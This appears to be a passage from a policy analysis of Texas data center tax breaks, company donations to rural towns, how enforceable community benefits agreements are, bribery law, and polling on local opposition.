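The Tribune reports $343 million in donations and investments, and the sales tax exemption will cost $1.3 billion in 2026. By the simplest comparison, companies gave back about 26 cents for every dollar they saved. But if the $343 million includes all of QTS's ten-year water pledge, one year's spending would be closer to $118 million, or 9 cents on the dollar. Excluding payments that companies owed anyway, like those Royer describes in Temple, would lower the figure further.

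The exemption also covers data centers in Dallas, San Antonio and other cities, where most of the industry is. Nobody has published how much of the $1.3 billion relates to rural sites, so the full amount can't be fairly compared with what companies spend on water towers and museum repairs in rural Texas.

The comparison is more favorable to the companies when it covers only local tax breaks. Cobler and Keemahill reviewed local agreements and put the waived taxes at more than $1 billion. If the agreements run for ten years, that is about $100 million a year, close to the estimated $118 million in community spending for a year. The two amounts may not cover the same places, and the review did not include every data center. Still, the companies may give roughly as much as local governments forgo, though far less than the state forgoes.

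The exemption costs about $40 a year per Texan, or roughly $13,000 a year for the 317 residents of Turkey. QTS has promised the town a $3 million tower. Turkey gains far more from the tower than it loses through the exemption, so its officials have little reason to refuse the gift to protect the state budget. Most of the exemption's cost falls on taxpayers in places that will never receive a gift from a data center company.

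The state recovers some money through the school finance system. In the earlier example, a $1 billion data center saved the state $6 million a year in school funding. If the whole $1 billion went to exempt purchases, the state would first give up $62.5 million in sales tax. Savings on school funding would take more than ten years to recover it, and longer if the equipment lost value or the tenant bought more servers tax-free. This assumes that the data center would not have come to Texas without the exemption.

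### Would the projects go elsewhere?

The industry argues that without the exemption, companies would build in other states, and that data centers pay large taxes even with it. The second claim is well supported. Temple's projected $7 million a year per project is a significant sum for a city of its size, and the additional school taxes are likely to be larger. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition also told state legislators in April that data centers rely on local electricians, plumbers and technicians, the Austin Chronicle reported.

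The evidence is mixed on whether tax breaks change where companies locate. The economist Timothy Bartik concluded in a 2018 research review that typical business incentives change between 2% and 25% of the location decisions they are meant to influence. Tax breaks may influence data centers more than most businesses, because data centers spend so much on equipment and can serve customers from far away. More than 30 states now offer them a sales tax break. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data center investment that received the state's exemption would not have come without it.

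These estimates lead to very different conclusions for Texas. Suppose companies make $1 billion of exempt purchases and the exemption was decisive for 90% of them. The state forgoes $62.5 million and gains about $54 million in school savings over ten years, before any loss in value. That is close to breaking even, and local governments gain as well. If the exemption was decisive for only 25%, the state still forgoes $62.5 million but gains just $15 million. (The example leaves out the electricity exemption, which makes the deal worse for the state, and other taxes on the companies and their workers, which make it better.)

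Virginia's estimate predates the AI boom, and the exemption is probably less decisive in Texas today. Developers have already requested far more power than the grid can supply. When power is the main constraint, a company that leaves because of sales tax may free up capacity for the next one in the queue. Texas would lose investment only if so many left that power went unused. But companies replace their servers every few years, and a tenant that owed 6.25% sales tax on each replacement would have a reason to install its next servers elsewhere.

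Google sought local property tax relief worth $70 million to $80 million for a data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, near Duluth, and offered about $130 million to extend utilities and infrastructure to its own site, MPR News (2026) reported. A supporter of the project who spoke of "our potential investment" said Minnesota's clean electricity law was a huge part of the state's appeal. Google later dropped its tax request, reduced the size of the project and won approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota after protests delay council vote*. So the property tax break was not essential there, though this is only one case and Minnesota also exempts data center equipment from its sales tax.

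Sales tax exemptions probably have more influence on which state a company chooses, while abatements affect where it builds within that state. Texas counties that compete with abatements may therefore be taking projects from one another without bringing any more to Texas. If they all stopped offering abatements, most would collect more tax, but a county that stops alone risks losing a project to its neighbor.

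Besides attracting companies, abatements can help county officials negotiate conditions on new projects. Bell County, which includes Temple, considered excluding data centers from its abatements, but the commissioners postponed the change. Officials argued that they would lose their leverage over new projects, according to Texas Scorecard's *Bell County Postpones Removing Data Centers From Tax Abatements*. That concern is reasonable for a county with no zoning power, but the county obtains conditions by giving up revenue that a city with zoning power might not have to give up.

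### Proposals to end the exemption

Other critics had already called for repealing the sales tax exemption when Governor Abbott recommended it in June 2026. The Texas Farmers Union wanted the state to end data centers' tax subsidies and halt new construction until it had stronger rules on water and power. The state Senate's finance committee planned to review the tax breaks in July.

Lawmakers could also keep the exemption and ask for more in return. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature would have tied it to energy-saving measures such as liquid cooling and efficient servers. A similar condition could require companies to report their water use or make payments to the communities around their sites. Taxing the exempt purchases at one-sixth of the normal sales tax rate would raise about $217 million a year at their current volume, almost twice the estimated $118 million in annual community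 spending. Elected officials would decide how to spend that revenue.

The Texas Tribune has reported that Governor Abbott lost his reelection, so he will not sign or veto any repeal of the sales tax exemption. The Tribune also reported that state regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers. The legislature next meets in January 2027 and will have to decide whether a repeal applies only to new projects or also to those the comptroller has already certified. Companies made some investments expecting 10 to 20 years without sales tax, so ending the exemption early would be unfair to them and might discourage others. But if every certified project keeps its exemption, the state will go on losing large sums well into the 2030s.

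Chapter 312, the law that permits local abatements, expires on September 1, 2029, unless the legislature renews it. Lawmakers let a separate program of school tax breaks lapse at the end of 2022, then replaced it the following year.

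## Which promises can be enforced

QTS has not named a project for $232 million of its Texas water pledge or promised that money to any particular town, so no town can sue if QTS never spends it. The town of Turkey is in a better position because QTS named both the town and the tower, but that public promise is not a contract.

### From press releases to contracts

Courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave or promised something in return, and a company that announces a gift asks for nothing. Texas courts make an exception when someone reasonably relied on a promise and lost money as a result, but they usually award only the loss. If Turkey hired engineers to design the tower and QTS then withdrew, the town might recover the engineers' fees but probably not the $3 million. The broader agreement with Turkey that QTS and Lancium announced in October may be easier to enforce,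 depending on its terms. Some signed agreements, like Lacy Lakeview's with Infrakey, are nonbinding.

A completed donation is safer than a promise. Once Stamford's museum has its $400,000, the donor cannot take the money back just because its plans have changed, though the museum cannot demand more.

Conditions on a grant mainly protect the donor. A school that spent one of Meta's Bell County grants on something the program does not allow might have to repay it. If a recipient meets the conditions and the company withholds an installment, the recipient can usually sue for it, but other residents cannot.

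Development and tax agreements give Texas local governments their best chance of an enforceable promise. Public Citizen explains that besides abatements under Chapter 312, cities and counties can offer incentives under Chapters 380 and 381 of the Local Government Code. If the company breaks the agreement, the city or county can sue, but it may not need to, because it can withhold the tax break. The Texas Tribune reported that Bosque County's abatement requires CyrusOne to repair roads damaged during construction and to meet goals for jobs and economic impact. It also has a "buy local" provision. Jeff Snowden, whose firm the county hired to negotiate the deal, says such agreements can also cover noise, lighting and the distance between buildings and property lines. The county can no longer withhold the tax break once the abatement ends, so a permanent noise limit needs some other penalty.

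Rowan's $38.5 million infrastructure deal with Temple includes $25 million that an opponent says the company already owed under existing contracts. That $25 million may be the easiest part for the city to collect.

In a community benefits agreement, a developer promises specific benefits to a community, which usually agrees in return to support the project or not to oppose it. A city can sign one, and so can a coalition of residents, unions or charities. Normally only the signers can sue to enforce it. The company redeveloping a former oil refinery in Philadelphia signed a commitment with 16 local groups, which can go to court after trying mediation or arbitration, according to WHYY's *The PES refinery redeveloper signed a 'community benefits commitment' with 16 groups*.

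*Powering Progress*, a guide from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, says Texas law prevents local governments from requiring or enforcing community benefits agreements. That is too broad if it includes tax agreements, because Chapter 312 lets a local government recover waived tax from a company that does not build what it promised. The Texas Tribune has also reported that cities and counties are writing restrictions into their incentive agreements. A Texas county probably cannot require community benefits as a condition of permission to build, but it can require them in exchange for a tax break. A residents' group can also negotiate its own contract with the developer.

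The table shows what typically happens to each kind of promise when a project changes, though the terms of a particular contract can alter the result.

| Promise | The company sells the project | The company builds less | The company goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press-release pledge | The buyer owes nothing | The company can reduce the pledge | The town probably gets nothing |
| Completed donation | The recipient keeps it | The recipient keeps it | The recipient usually keeps it, but a bankruptcy trustee can sometimes recover recent gifts |
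| Grant with conditions | The seller still owes any unpaid installments; the buyer owes them only if it takes over the grant | The conditions decide | The recipient competes with other creditors for unpaid installments |
| Development or tax agreement | The buyer usually has to accept the terms to keep the tax break | The company may lose the tax break or owe back taxes | Promised payments may stop, but a lien on the property backs any tax due |
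| Community benefits agreement | The buyer has to comply if it takes over the agreement or if the terms attach to the land | Payments fall if the agreement ties them to each building | The community competes with other creditors unless the company set money aside |

Ordinary property tax is safer than any of these promises. In Texas the lien for unpaid property tax generally comes ahead of the mortgage, so a local government can expect to collect even if the owner fails, provided the property is still worth something.

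### What bribery law allows

Texas makes it a crime to offer or accept a benefit in return for a public official's vote or other decision, according to Justia's *Section 36.02. Bribery* (2023). The Texas Legislature's *Penal Code* defines a benefit as anything that people would reasonably regard as financial gain, including gain to another person in whose welfare the official has "a direct and substantial interest". Paying after the vote is no defense, according to the text published by the Texas Ethics Commission. The crime is a second-degree felony, which carries 2 to 20 years in prison. For political contributions, prosecutors have to prove an express agreement to trade the money for a specific decision.

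Texas also restricts gifts to officials when nobody asks for anything in return. Justia's *Section 36.08. Gift to Public Servant by Person Subject to His Jurisdiction* (2021) bars officials at a regulatory agency from accepting benefits from companies the agency regulates. It also covers officials with discretion over government contracts and payments, which should include commissioners considering an abatement. Knowingly offering a prohibited gift is a Class A misdemeanor, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Penal Code Section 36.09*, and can mean up to a year in jail. The law makes exceptions for noncash items worth less than $50 and for meals that officials accept as guests, so the barbecue in Medina County was probably legal.

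Section 81.032 of the Local Government Code lets a commissioners court accept donations to carry out the county's legal functions, and cities have similar powers. The officials who vote to accept the money normally don't personally benefit from it.

Still, an explicit exchange of money for approval is risky. Daniel Metzger, a legal expert at Columbia University, told Hoplamazian that anti-bribery laws make such exchanges difficult for local governments, but that governments can make binding agreements for benefits connected to the harm a project may cause. The U.S. Supreme Court has applied a similar principle to building permits, requiring any condition to relate to the project's effects and be roughly proportional to them. A city could probably require a data center to help pay for a fire engine that the site needs, but it would have trouble requiring the company to fund a museum. Cities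 can bargain more freely over tax abatements, because no company is entitled to one.

Suppose a developer asks a county for an abatement, and county staff estimate that the developer's construction workers will add $300,000 a year to the cost of the ambulance service. The developer offers to pay that amount every year until construction ends. The county puts the payment in the abatement agreement, gives the required notice and votes in public, and no commissioner has a financial interest in the deal. The arrangement is lawful, and the county can sue if the developer stops paying.

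Suppose the developer privately offers a commissioner a $300,000 donation to a youth charity in return for his vote, and the charity would use the money to pay the salary of the commissioner's wife. The developer commits bribery by making the offer, even if the commissioner refuses. The commissioner commits bribery if he agrees. This is true even if the charity does good work.

An offer to give the county library $300,000 if the commissioners approve the abatement is harder to judge. Nobody gains personally, so a bribery charge would probably fail, but a cautious company would still avoid saying that the gift depended on the vote. However, the more a company separates its gift from the vote, the less the county can do if the gift never arrives. Writing the payment into the abatement agreement would make it enforceable and show the public what the county was getting for its lost tax revenue.

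The Texas Ethics Commission says that local prosecutors, not the commission, handle bribery complaints. This can be awkward in a small county, because the commissioners court approves the prosecutor's budget.

### Lancaster's $20 million agreement

Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated a 20-year community benefits agreement for three data center buildings on two campuses. The developer Chirisa Technology Parks and its affiliates will pay $10 million into an economic development fund and $10 million into a sustainability fund, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. They also agreed to use only clean electricity, take no more than 20,000 gallons of city water a day at each campus, try to hire locally, and report on their energy use every April. The city gave them no tax breaks.

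The City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), in a November 2025 draft, protects the promised money well. It would require the owners to provide a $20 million letter of credit, a bank's commitment to pay if they do not. The city could accept a guarantee instead, but only from a company worth at least $100 million. If an owner missed a payment and did not make it within ten business days of a notice, the city could collect from the bank without suing. Anyone who bought a property would have to take over the owner's obligations.

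Under the draft, the owners owed almost nothing until they had their final permits and a construction loan and had started building. Each of the two buildings on the eastern campus triggered $10 million in contributions, so if the developers built only one, Lancaster would receive half the advertised total. The western campus added nothing to either fund. Residents had no right to enforce the agreement, and the city could recover no more from an owner than that owner's stake in the property.

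The promises on energy and hiring were weaker still. The owners could meet the clean-energy requirement by buying renewable energy certificates, which let a company claim credit for clean power generated elsewhere in the country. A ten-year contract would satisfy the requirement for the full 20 years. The owners also had to set percentage goals for local hiring, but they only had to make "good faith efforts" to reach them. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* criticizes this kind of flexible wording and notes that small communities may lack the money and staff to enforce an agreement. A clear term, like the water limit, is much easier to enforce. If an owner kept exceeding the limit, the city could ask a court to shut down operations.

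Lancaster got these terms even though it had little power to refuse the project. Its zoning officer had already advised that the existing rules allowed data centers, and the developers had bought the land and begun demolition. But the city was preparing stricter zoning, and it agreed to exempt the project if the developers filed plans for the western campus within two years. A Texas county has no zoning rules to waive, so it may have to give up tax revenue to get similar terms.

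### Saline Township's settlement

Saline Township, Michigan, which has 2,277 residents, won its benefits by settling a lawsuit. In September 2025 its board voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a data center. The developer, Related Digital, sued two days later, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate land use (Planet Detroit, 2025). The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, warned that the company might add a claim for damages. He said another Michigan township had recently been ordered to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, though he called such outcomes "rare" (Planet Detroit, 2025).

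The developers offered Saline Township $2 million for preserving farmland, $2 million for community projects and $5 million for fire services. The township board asked for $4 million for farmland and $8 million for fire services, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. It got both, which raised the total from $9 million to $14 million. The settlement also limits noise to 55 decibels, prohibits the use of water for cooling and sets up a fund for closing the site. Related Digital will pay to fix neighbors' wells if its operations dry them up, according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025).

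The settlement is a consent judgment, which a court can enforce as its own order. It is stronger than an ordinary contract because a company that ignored the noise limit would risk being held in contempt. Related Digital made a separate written commitment not to develop its land in neighboring Bridgewater Township. That land has no conservation easement, a recorded restriction that binds later owners, so a buyer could still build there, as Swanson (2025) noted. The companies' later $10 million gift for the city of Saline's recreation center was also separate from the judgment.

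Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the township should have asked for much more and said the amount was "probably a joke" to the developer. The $14 million is about 0.03% of the project's reported $43 billion cost, which supports his view. But Lucas, who called the settlement "the lesser of two evils", argued that the township would have lost these protections if it had lost in court. The township also kept some leverage. Michigan Public (2026) reported in July that it had approved a much smaller tax break than one of the companies had proposed.

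Texas counties have no zoning power, so they would have less to trade in a lawsuit. Hill County replaced its moratorium with a checklist of requirements for developers (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*). Robert Paterson, a land-use law professor at the University of Texas at Austin, does not expect other counties to try a moratorium after the lawsuit against Hill County (Texas Standard, *Rural Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*). A checklist is safer than a moratorium, but a developer that wants no tax break may be able to ignore any item that state law does not already require.

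### How Corpus Christi's deal weakened

A contract can lose its value without anyone breaking it, as happened in Corpus Christi with a cryptocurrency mine. Like a data center, the mine is full of computers that use a great deal of electricity, but they earn bitcoin rather than serve customers. In 2022 the city council approved industrial district agreements with the developer, Bootstrap Energy. Under such an agreement, a Texas city leaves an industrial site outside its limits, and the owner makes payments to the city instead of paying city taxes.

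A city presentation forecast $32 million to $50 million in revenue over ten years, according to Texas Observer's *Last Year, a Corpus Christi Cryptomine Guzzled over 11 Million Gallons*. In return, the city removed the site from its limits, which would save Bootstrap more than $70.5 million in franchise fees and sales tax on electricity. The forecast assumed two large mines. Cryptocurrency prices then fell, and Bootstrap proposed replacing the second phase with battery storage, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Cryptocurrency price collapse leads Texas bitcoin mine developer to target battery storage* (2023). KRIS 6 News' *Northwest Bitcoin mining facility up for deliberation* reported that Bootstrap also asked the city to extend its construction deadline from the end of 2023 to 2025. In December 2023, Bootstrap sold the one mine it had built to Peak Mining.

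The city renegotiated the agreement in 2024 and dropped the tax on the mine's computers, which was supposed to be the largest source of revenue. From February 2023 to January 2025, the operators paid the city $2,639 in lieu of taxes. Two average years at the low end of the forecast would have brought in $6.4 million, although a smaller project in its first years would have paid less. *Corpus Christi City Council clashes over cryptocurrency mining plant agreement* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the rewritten agreement also left details of the original promises unclear.

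An assurance about the Bitcoin mine's water use also proved wrong. The Corpus Christi City Council heard in 2022 that the mine would not need city utilities, according to Texas Campaign for the Environment's *Bitcoin Mining Site Quietly Begins Pulling Water Amid Corpus Christi Drought*, but it used 11.6 million gallons of city water from May to August 2025, during a drought. City Council member Roland Barrera, who helped broker the original deal, has considered asking the council to end the current agreement before it expires in 2039.

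The revenue forecast was not a guarantee, and the city agreed to the new terms. Nueces County did much better with ordinary taxes, collecting nearly $1 million in property tax from the operators in January 2026 alone.

### Whether a town should negotiate

Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute told Hoplamazian that the evidence on whether benefits agreements help communities is mixed, especially for smaller towns. She said that developers usually have more bargaining power, and that a town counting on the money can struggle if the company sells the project or goes bankrupt. Data center agreements are too new to provide much evidence. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, by the Federation of American Scientists, reports finding only one, Lancaster's, that was both fully executed and publicly posted.

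The AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* argues more broadly against relying on these agreements, because each covers a single project while a law can cover them all. It adds that a few residents may make concessions that others never agreed to, which weakens organized opposition. In Lancaster, a community group said it received the agreement only two days before the council vote.

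But a town that cannot stop a project may have to choose between an imperfect agreement and none. Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026) reports that Frederick County, Maryland, negotiated more than $110 million in community investments after approving a data center campus. The developer also agreed to reduce the planned development by nearly 20%. Small places can sometimes negotiate large payments too. Columbia Law School reports that Byron, New York, which has fewer than 3,000 residents, negotiated almost $25 million over 20 years from a solar project.

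A Texas county with no power to refuse a data center is usually better off negotiating, as long as the benefits are worth more than the tax it waives. AI Now's objection is a good reason to keep the protection of future laws. A county could sign an agreement now and still require the company to follow any stricter rules the legislature passes later.

### Clauses that protect a town

WRI recommends several of the protections below, and others follow from the problems in Lancaster, Saline Township and Corpus Christi.

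- The company owes stated amounts on stated dates. The October agreement with Turkey reportedly covers up to $15.5 million, perhaps including the $3 million for the tower, and "up to" could mean much less.
- The company owes a minimum even if it builds less than planned. In St. Louis, a developer will pay the city $15,000 for every $100,000 by which local tax revenue falls short of projections. The same clause in Corpus Christi would have guaranteed about $480,000 a year at the low end of the city's forecast.
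- The parent company signs the agreement along with the local subsidiary, which may own little besides the site.
- The company puts money in escrow or provides a letter of credit before construction begins.
- Any buyer takes over every obligation, and the town records the lasting restrictions against the land.
- The company repays waived taxes if it misses its targets, and pays a daily penalty for exceeding limits on noise or water.
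- The company meters its water and publishes the readings, and the town can inspect the meters.
- Named residents or local groups can sue if the town does not.
- The town holds a public hearing before it changes the agreement, and publishes an estimate of what the change would cost.
- The company pays for lawyers and technical experts whom the town chooses.

A small town is unlikely to get all of these. The letter of credit is probably the most valuable, because the bank has to pay even if the company is bankrupt and the town cannot afford a lawsuit.

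## Whether the money wins residents over

Opposition to data centers in Texas held steady through the summer of 2026, while companies were paying for local projects. In an August poll by the Texas Politics Project (2026), a research group at the University of Texas at Austin, 57% of registered voters opposed building a data center in their community and 30% supported it, compared with 56% and 29% in June. These statewide polls provide little evidence of how a gift changes opinion in the town that receives it. The best evidence on that comes from individual towns and from research on other unpopular projects.

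### What Texans told pollsters

YouGov conducted both polls online, with 1,200 registered voters in each. The first ran June 5–12, according to the Texas Politics Project's *June Poll Finds a Competitive U.S. Senate race in Texas* (2026), and the second ran August 5–13. Both times YouGov asked, "do you support or oppose the construction of a data center in your community?" The margin of error was 2.8 percentage points, or about 3.5 after adjusting for weighting, so a one-point change could be sampling error.

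| Registered voters | June: support | June: oppose | August: support | August: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 56% | 30% | 57% |
| Rural | 22% | 62% | 25% | 60% |
| Suburban | 25% | 60% | 26% | 60% |
| Republicans | 42% | 44% | 45% | 43% |
| Independents | 17% | 62% | 19% | 54% |
| Democrats | 15% | 71% | 15% | 75% |

City dwellers were less hostile, with 36% in favor and 45% opposed in June. Strong opposition among rural voters fell from 50% in June to 44% in August, but rural figures are much less precise than statewide ones. If a fifth of the sample was rural, or about 240 people, the margin of error would be more than six points, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

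James Henson, who co-directs the poll, told The Texas Tribune (2026) in June that the pushback had "emerged more quickly and is more widespread" than Texans' usual response to economic development. Other pollsters have found majorities or pluralities against data centers. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in May that 65% of Americans in a March Quinnipiac poll opposed an AI data center in their community. The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2026), a free-market research institute, and the polling firm Overton Insights surveyed 1,167 likely Texas voters on August 24–26. FOX 4's *Texas voters split on top races, oppose data centers and Flock-style cameras* (2026) reports that those voters opposed data centers.

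Opinion has moved faster in Wisconsin, where the share of voters who told Marquette University's pollsters that data centers cost more than they are worth rose from 55% in October to 69% in March and then to 76%, according to Straight Arrow's *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*. The steadier numbers in Texas should not be credited to gifts, because the two Texas polls were only two months apart and used different questions, and opposition there may have risen mostly before June.

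### Why the objections are hard to buy off

In August the Texas Politics Project also asked voters how building more data centers would affect 13 issues. More voters expected a positive effect than a negative one on local jobs (49% to 24%) and local tax revenue (42% to 26%). Only 30% supported a data center in their own community, so at least 19% expected a benefit for local jobs but either opposed a data center nearby or had no opinion.

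Voters worried mainly about the natural environment nearby, the water supply, local energy bills, the electric grid and the quality of life of people living nearby. More than half expected harm in each case, and at least 41% of all voters predicted a "large negative impact." On the environment, 61% expected harm and 17% expected a benefit. Voters were closely divided on the local economy, with 39% expecting harm and 33% expecting a benefit. Many apparently thought that the new jobs and tax revenue would not make up for the harm, or would go to other people.

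Only some gifts address these worries. A new water tower gives a town a more reliable supply, though it does little to ease the larger worry about the aquifer. Money for home insulation lowers some families' bills, but a museum grant does nothing about noise or the grid. A company would probably change more minds by fixing the problem itself, as Google did in Haskell County by using air cooling, than by giving money to an unrelated cause.

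Some of the opposition may come from pessimism about AI rather than objections to a particular site. Henson (2026), in *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI*, notes that the groups most opposed to data centers also tend to be the most pessimistic about AI. In June, 55% of rural Texans expected AI to hurt the economy, compared with 36% of city dwellers. The pollsters did not ask people why they opposed data centers, so the pattern could have another cause. But earlier data centers, built for cloud computing, drew little protest, which supports his view. If he is right, repairing a town's pipes will do little to reduce this part of the opposition.

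People's answers can change when a survey question attaches conditions to a project. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) describes a national web survey of 5,428 people, conducted from January 30 to February 3, in which voters backed building data centers powered by clean energy by 25 points. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, and people support construction in general more easily than construction nearby. Still, the gap between that result and Quinnipiac's is very large.

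The Republican polling firm Cygnal reached a similar conclusion after surveying 800 likely Texas voters. Brown (2026), in *Texas Statewide Data Centers Polling Memo*, writes that voters want "guardrails, not a ban". He reports support for making data centers pay their own costs and protect water while bringing jobs, local revenue and better infrastructure. The memo presents Governor Abbott's plan as the most popular approach, so it may be partly promotional. But it advises politicians to promise enforceable protections. Voters with these views may welcome a company's gift in addition to such protections but resent it as a substitute.

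### Why a statewide poll cannot measure a gift

Opinion in Turkey, where QTS has promised the water tower, could reverse completely without noticeably changing the statewide polling figure. The town has about one in every 100,000 Texans, so a random survey of 1,200 people would have to be repeated more than 80 times to reach one resident on average.

Both polls were also too early to measure reactions to these commitments. QTS announced its water pledge, including the tower, on August 31, more than two weeks after the August poll ended. The Colorado City Infrastructure Fund followed in September, and the broader agreement with Turkey in October.

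Measuring the effect of a gift would take at least two surveys, one before the announcement and one some months later, in both the town receiving the gift and a similar town getting a data center but no gift. Suppose opposition fell from 60% to 45% in the first town and from 60% to 55% in the second. Five points of the first town's drop would probably have happened anyway, and the gift would account for about ten. In a town of 3,000 people like Stamford, interviewing 400 residents each time would give a margin of error of nearly five points per survey, so researchers could detect a large effect but not a small one.

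A survey experiment would be cheaper. Researchers could describe the same data center to two randomly chosen groups, tell only one group about a gift, and compare the answers. This would measure how people react to the idea of a gift, but not how they feel after two years of truck traffic.

### Offers that towns accepted and refused

The $10 million gift to the recreation center in Saline, Michigan, is a good test because the companies made it when they no longer needed anyone's approval. Once it was clear the data center in neighboring Saline Township would go ahead, Mayor Brian Marl arranged a lunch with Oracle and the developers and showed them around the recreation center, Hoplamazian reports. On the Friday before the groundbreaking, he learned by phone that the companies wanted to help pay for the renovation.

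The Sun Times News' *Data Center Developers Pledge $10 Million for Saline Rec Center* (2026) describes a city recreation center with serious capital and operating problems. A local task force was already considering a property tax, grants and ways to rely less on the city's general fund, and it had about $2.7 million in federal money to use. The donors were Related Digital, Oracle, OpenAI, the builder Walbridge and QTS's owner, Blackstone. They chose work that the task force had already identified, so the gift was closer to a local priority than many corporate gifts are. When the companies announced the pledge, they had not explained how or when they would pay.

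Marl doubts that the gift changed many minds. "I don't think it's game-changing locally," he told Hoplamazian, and he was still taking calls and meetings from residents who wanted to stop the project. His opinion carries some weight because he helped bring in the money and has reason to call it a success. But a mayor hears mostly from people angry enough to call, not from families who were mildly pleased about the new pool.

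In Osage County, Oklahoma, a volunteer fire department turned down $250,000 from Google, more than its annual budget, because of the community's concerns about a planned data center. Volunteer departments depend on their neighbors for members and often for donations, and the firefighters may have thought that accepting would look like taking Google's side. Google would probably have been better off never making the offer, because the refusal gave opponents an example of local people whom the company's money did not win over.

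Osage County's elected officials had their own dispute with Google. Commissioner Steve Talburt refused to sign nondisclosure agreements. By his account, Google offered the county a few hundred thousand dollars a year in lieu of taxes, then cut it out of the tax agreement when the commissioners pushed back. The city of Sand Springs, which had annexed the site, negotiated tax agreements and contributions for community projects. A contractor for Google later visited Talburt and offered more money for county schools or infrastructure. He declined, saying the county was "not going to sell out". The offer may have looked like a poor substitute for the county's lost part in the tax deal.

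In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, NorthPoint Development offered to pay $10,000 to each of around 4,000 households, or about $40 million in total, if it could build a large data center for Amazon. Some residents have called the offer a bribe. It looks much more like buying consent than the water tower in Turkey, Texas, does, because the payment openly depends on permission to build and would go to private households. The tower costs almost as much per resident as Hazle Township would get per household, but Turkey's residents don't receive that money as cash.

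That doesn't make the Pennsylvania offer worse for residents. Each household would have cash to spend as it liked, including on moving away, while a company that gives to a museum or a pool chooses the benefit for everyone. A household payment is also easy to value and hard to exaggerate in a news release. Its main weakness is that a family 300 yards from the site would get the same $10,000 as one five miles away that never hears the fans.

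### Texans who welcome the money

Suzanne Bellsnyder, the Panhandle newspaper publisher who calls data centers an opportunity for rural communities with little to tax, makes the strongest case for accepting the money. Her argument does not depend on the companies' motives, because a water tower that a company builds for the sake of its reputation is just as useful to a town that cannot afford to replace its rusting tank.

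Most of the Texans who have publicly welcomed the companies' money are responsible for a budget. They include Mayor Charles Wilson of Lacy Lakeview and Mayor Tim Davis of Temple, who have talked mainly about tax revenue, and hospital executive Mike Huff, who endorsed a data center in front of a hostile crowd in Young County. Opponents more often talk about where they live. One Young County resident, whose home is next to the proposed Project Saltworks data center, told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that country living was based in "God and community and love for the land". A bigger donation is unlikely to persuade him, because he is not asking for money.

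The disagreement is therefore partly about who benefits and who is harmed. A hospital serves a whole county, while the noise affects the nearest homes, so it can be sensible for someone 20 miles away to favor a project and for its neighbors to oppose it. Gifts to well-known local institutions may please the majority and still leave the people who go to meetings as angry as before. In Temple, opponents were still fighting Rowan's last building when the council voted on the infrastructure deal.

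Tax revenue and lower bills may do more than gifts to make a town accept a data center. A data center has more than tripled the tax base of Ellendale, North Dakota, a town of 1,100. Mayor Don Flaherty negotiated no formal benefits from the developer, Applied Digital, and admits that may have been naive. Residents are saving on electricity because their utility sells more power to the data center, and the town plans to improve its senior center and ambulance hall. But some rents have doubled, and there is a constant hum at the edge of town. Flaherty thinks the benefits outweigh the worries. Families who had to leave because of the rent might disagree, and surveys of current residents would miss them.

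### What research on compensation has found

The best-known study of this question is *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee. In 1993, shortly before a referendum, they surveyed 305 people in an area of Switzerland where the government was considering a nuclear waste site. 50.8% said they would accept the site in their community. The economists then asked the same people again, adding that parliament had decided to compensate every resident, and acceptance fell to 24.6%.

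About 155 people accepted the site without payment, but only about 75 accepted it when offered money. Depending on the group, the offer was roughly $2,200, $4,400 or $6,500 per person per year, and the middle figure was close to a typical household's monthly income. When the researchers raised the offer to those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain the result as "crowding out". Many people were willing to accept the site because they felt that Switzerland's waste had to go somewhere and that their community should do its part. The offer of money led people to treat the decision as a sale instead of a civic duty, and the price was too low to persuade them. The researchers also considered whether people took the offer as a sign that the site was especially dangerous, but found little evidence for that.

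This finding probably applies only partly to data centers. Few Texans feel a civic duty to host a private company's computers, so a payment has less public spirit to crowd out. Most of the people Google or QTS want to persuade already oppose the data centers. A gift could still make some of them angrier, as in Osage County, but it is unlikely to halve support. The Swiss survey was also hypothetical, and it asked the same people twice, which may have led some to treat the second question as a test of their principles.

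Wind farms are a closer comparison. Like data centers, they are private projects that pay rural landowners and local governments, and their neighbors complain about noise and the loss of a view. Wind developers have offered benefits to nearby communities for years. In a 2019 study led by Ben Hoen of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, researchers surveyed about 1,700 Americans living within five miles of a wind turbine, and only 8% had a negative attitude toward it. People who received compensation were more positive, as were people who thought the planning process had been fair. The study cannot show how much the compensation changed attitudes, because landowners who already like wind power are more likely to sign a lease.

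Danish law required wind developers to compensate neighbors for lost property value and to offer local people shares. Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen found in a 2020 study that these schemes did little to increase local acceptance, and that some residents saw them as bribery. For many of the people the researchers interviewed, the payments came too late or addressed the wrong complaint.

How a developer presents the money also matters. *Community Benefits or Community Bribes?* (Walker, Russel and Kurz, 2017) reports an experiment within a postal survey about a wind farm, which found more support among people who learned that policy required developers to provide community benefits. People are more likely to ask what a company wants when its payment is voluntary than when it is required and looks like a cost of doing business.

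This finding is the most useful for Texas, where almost all of the giving is voluntary. If the legislature required every data center to pay a set amount to nearby communities, the money might win more acceptance than the same amount in donations. Companies would get less credit, but they would also have less reason to fear that a fire department would return the money. A payment in a public tax agreement, like the one Ascendant Site Solutions made with Haskell County, falls between a required payment and a donation.

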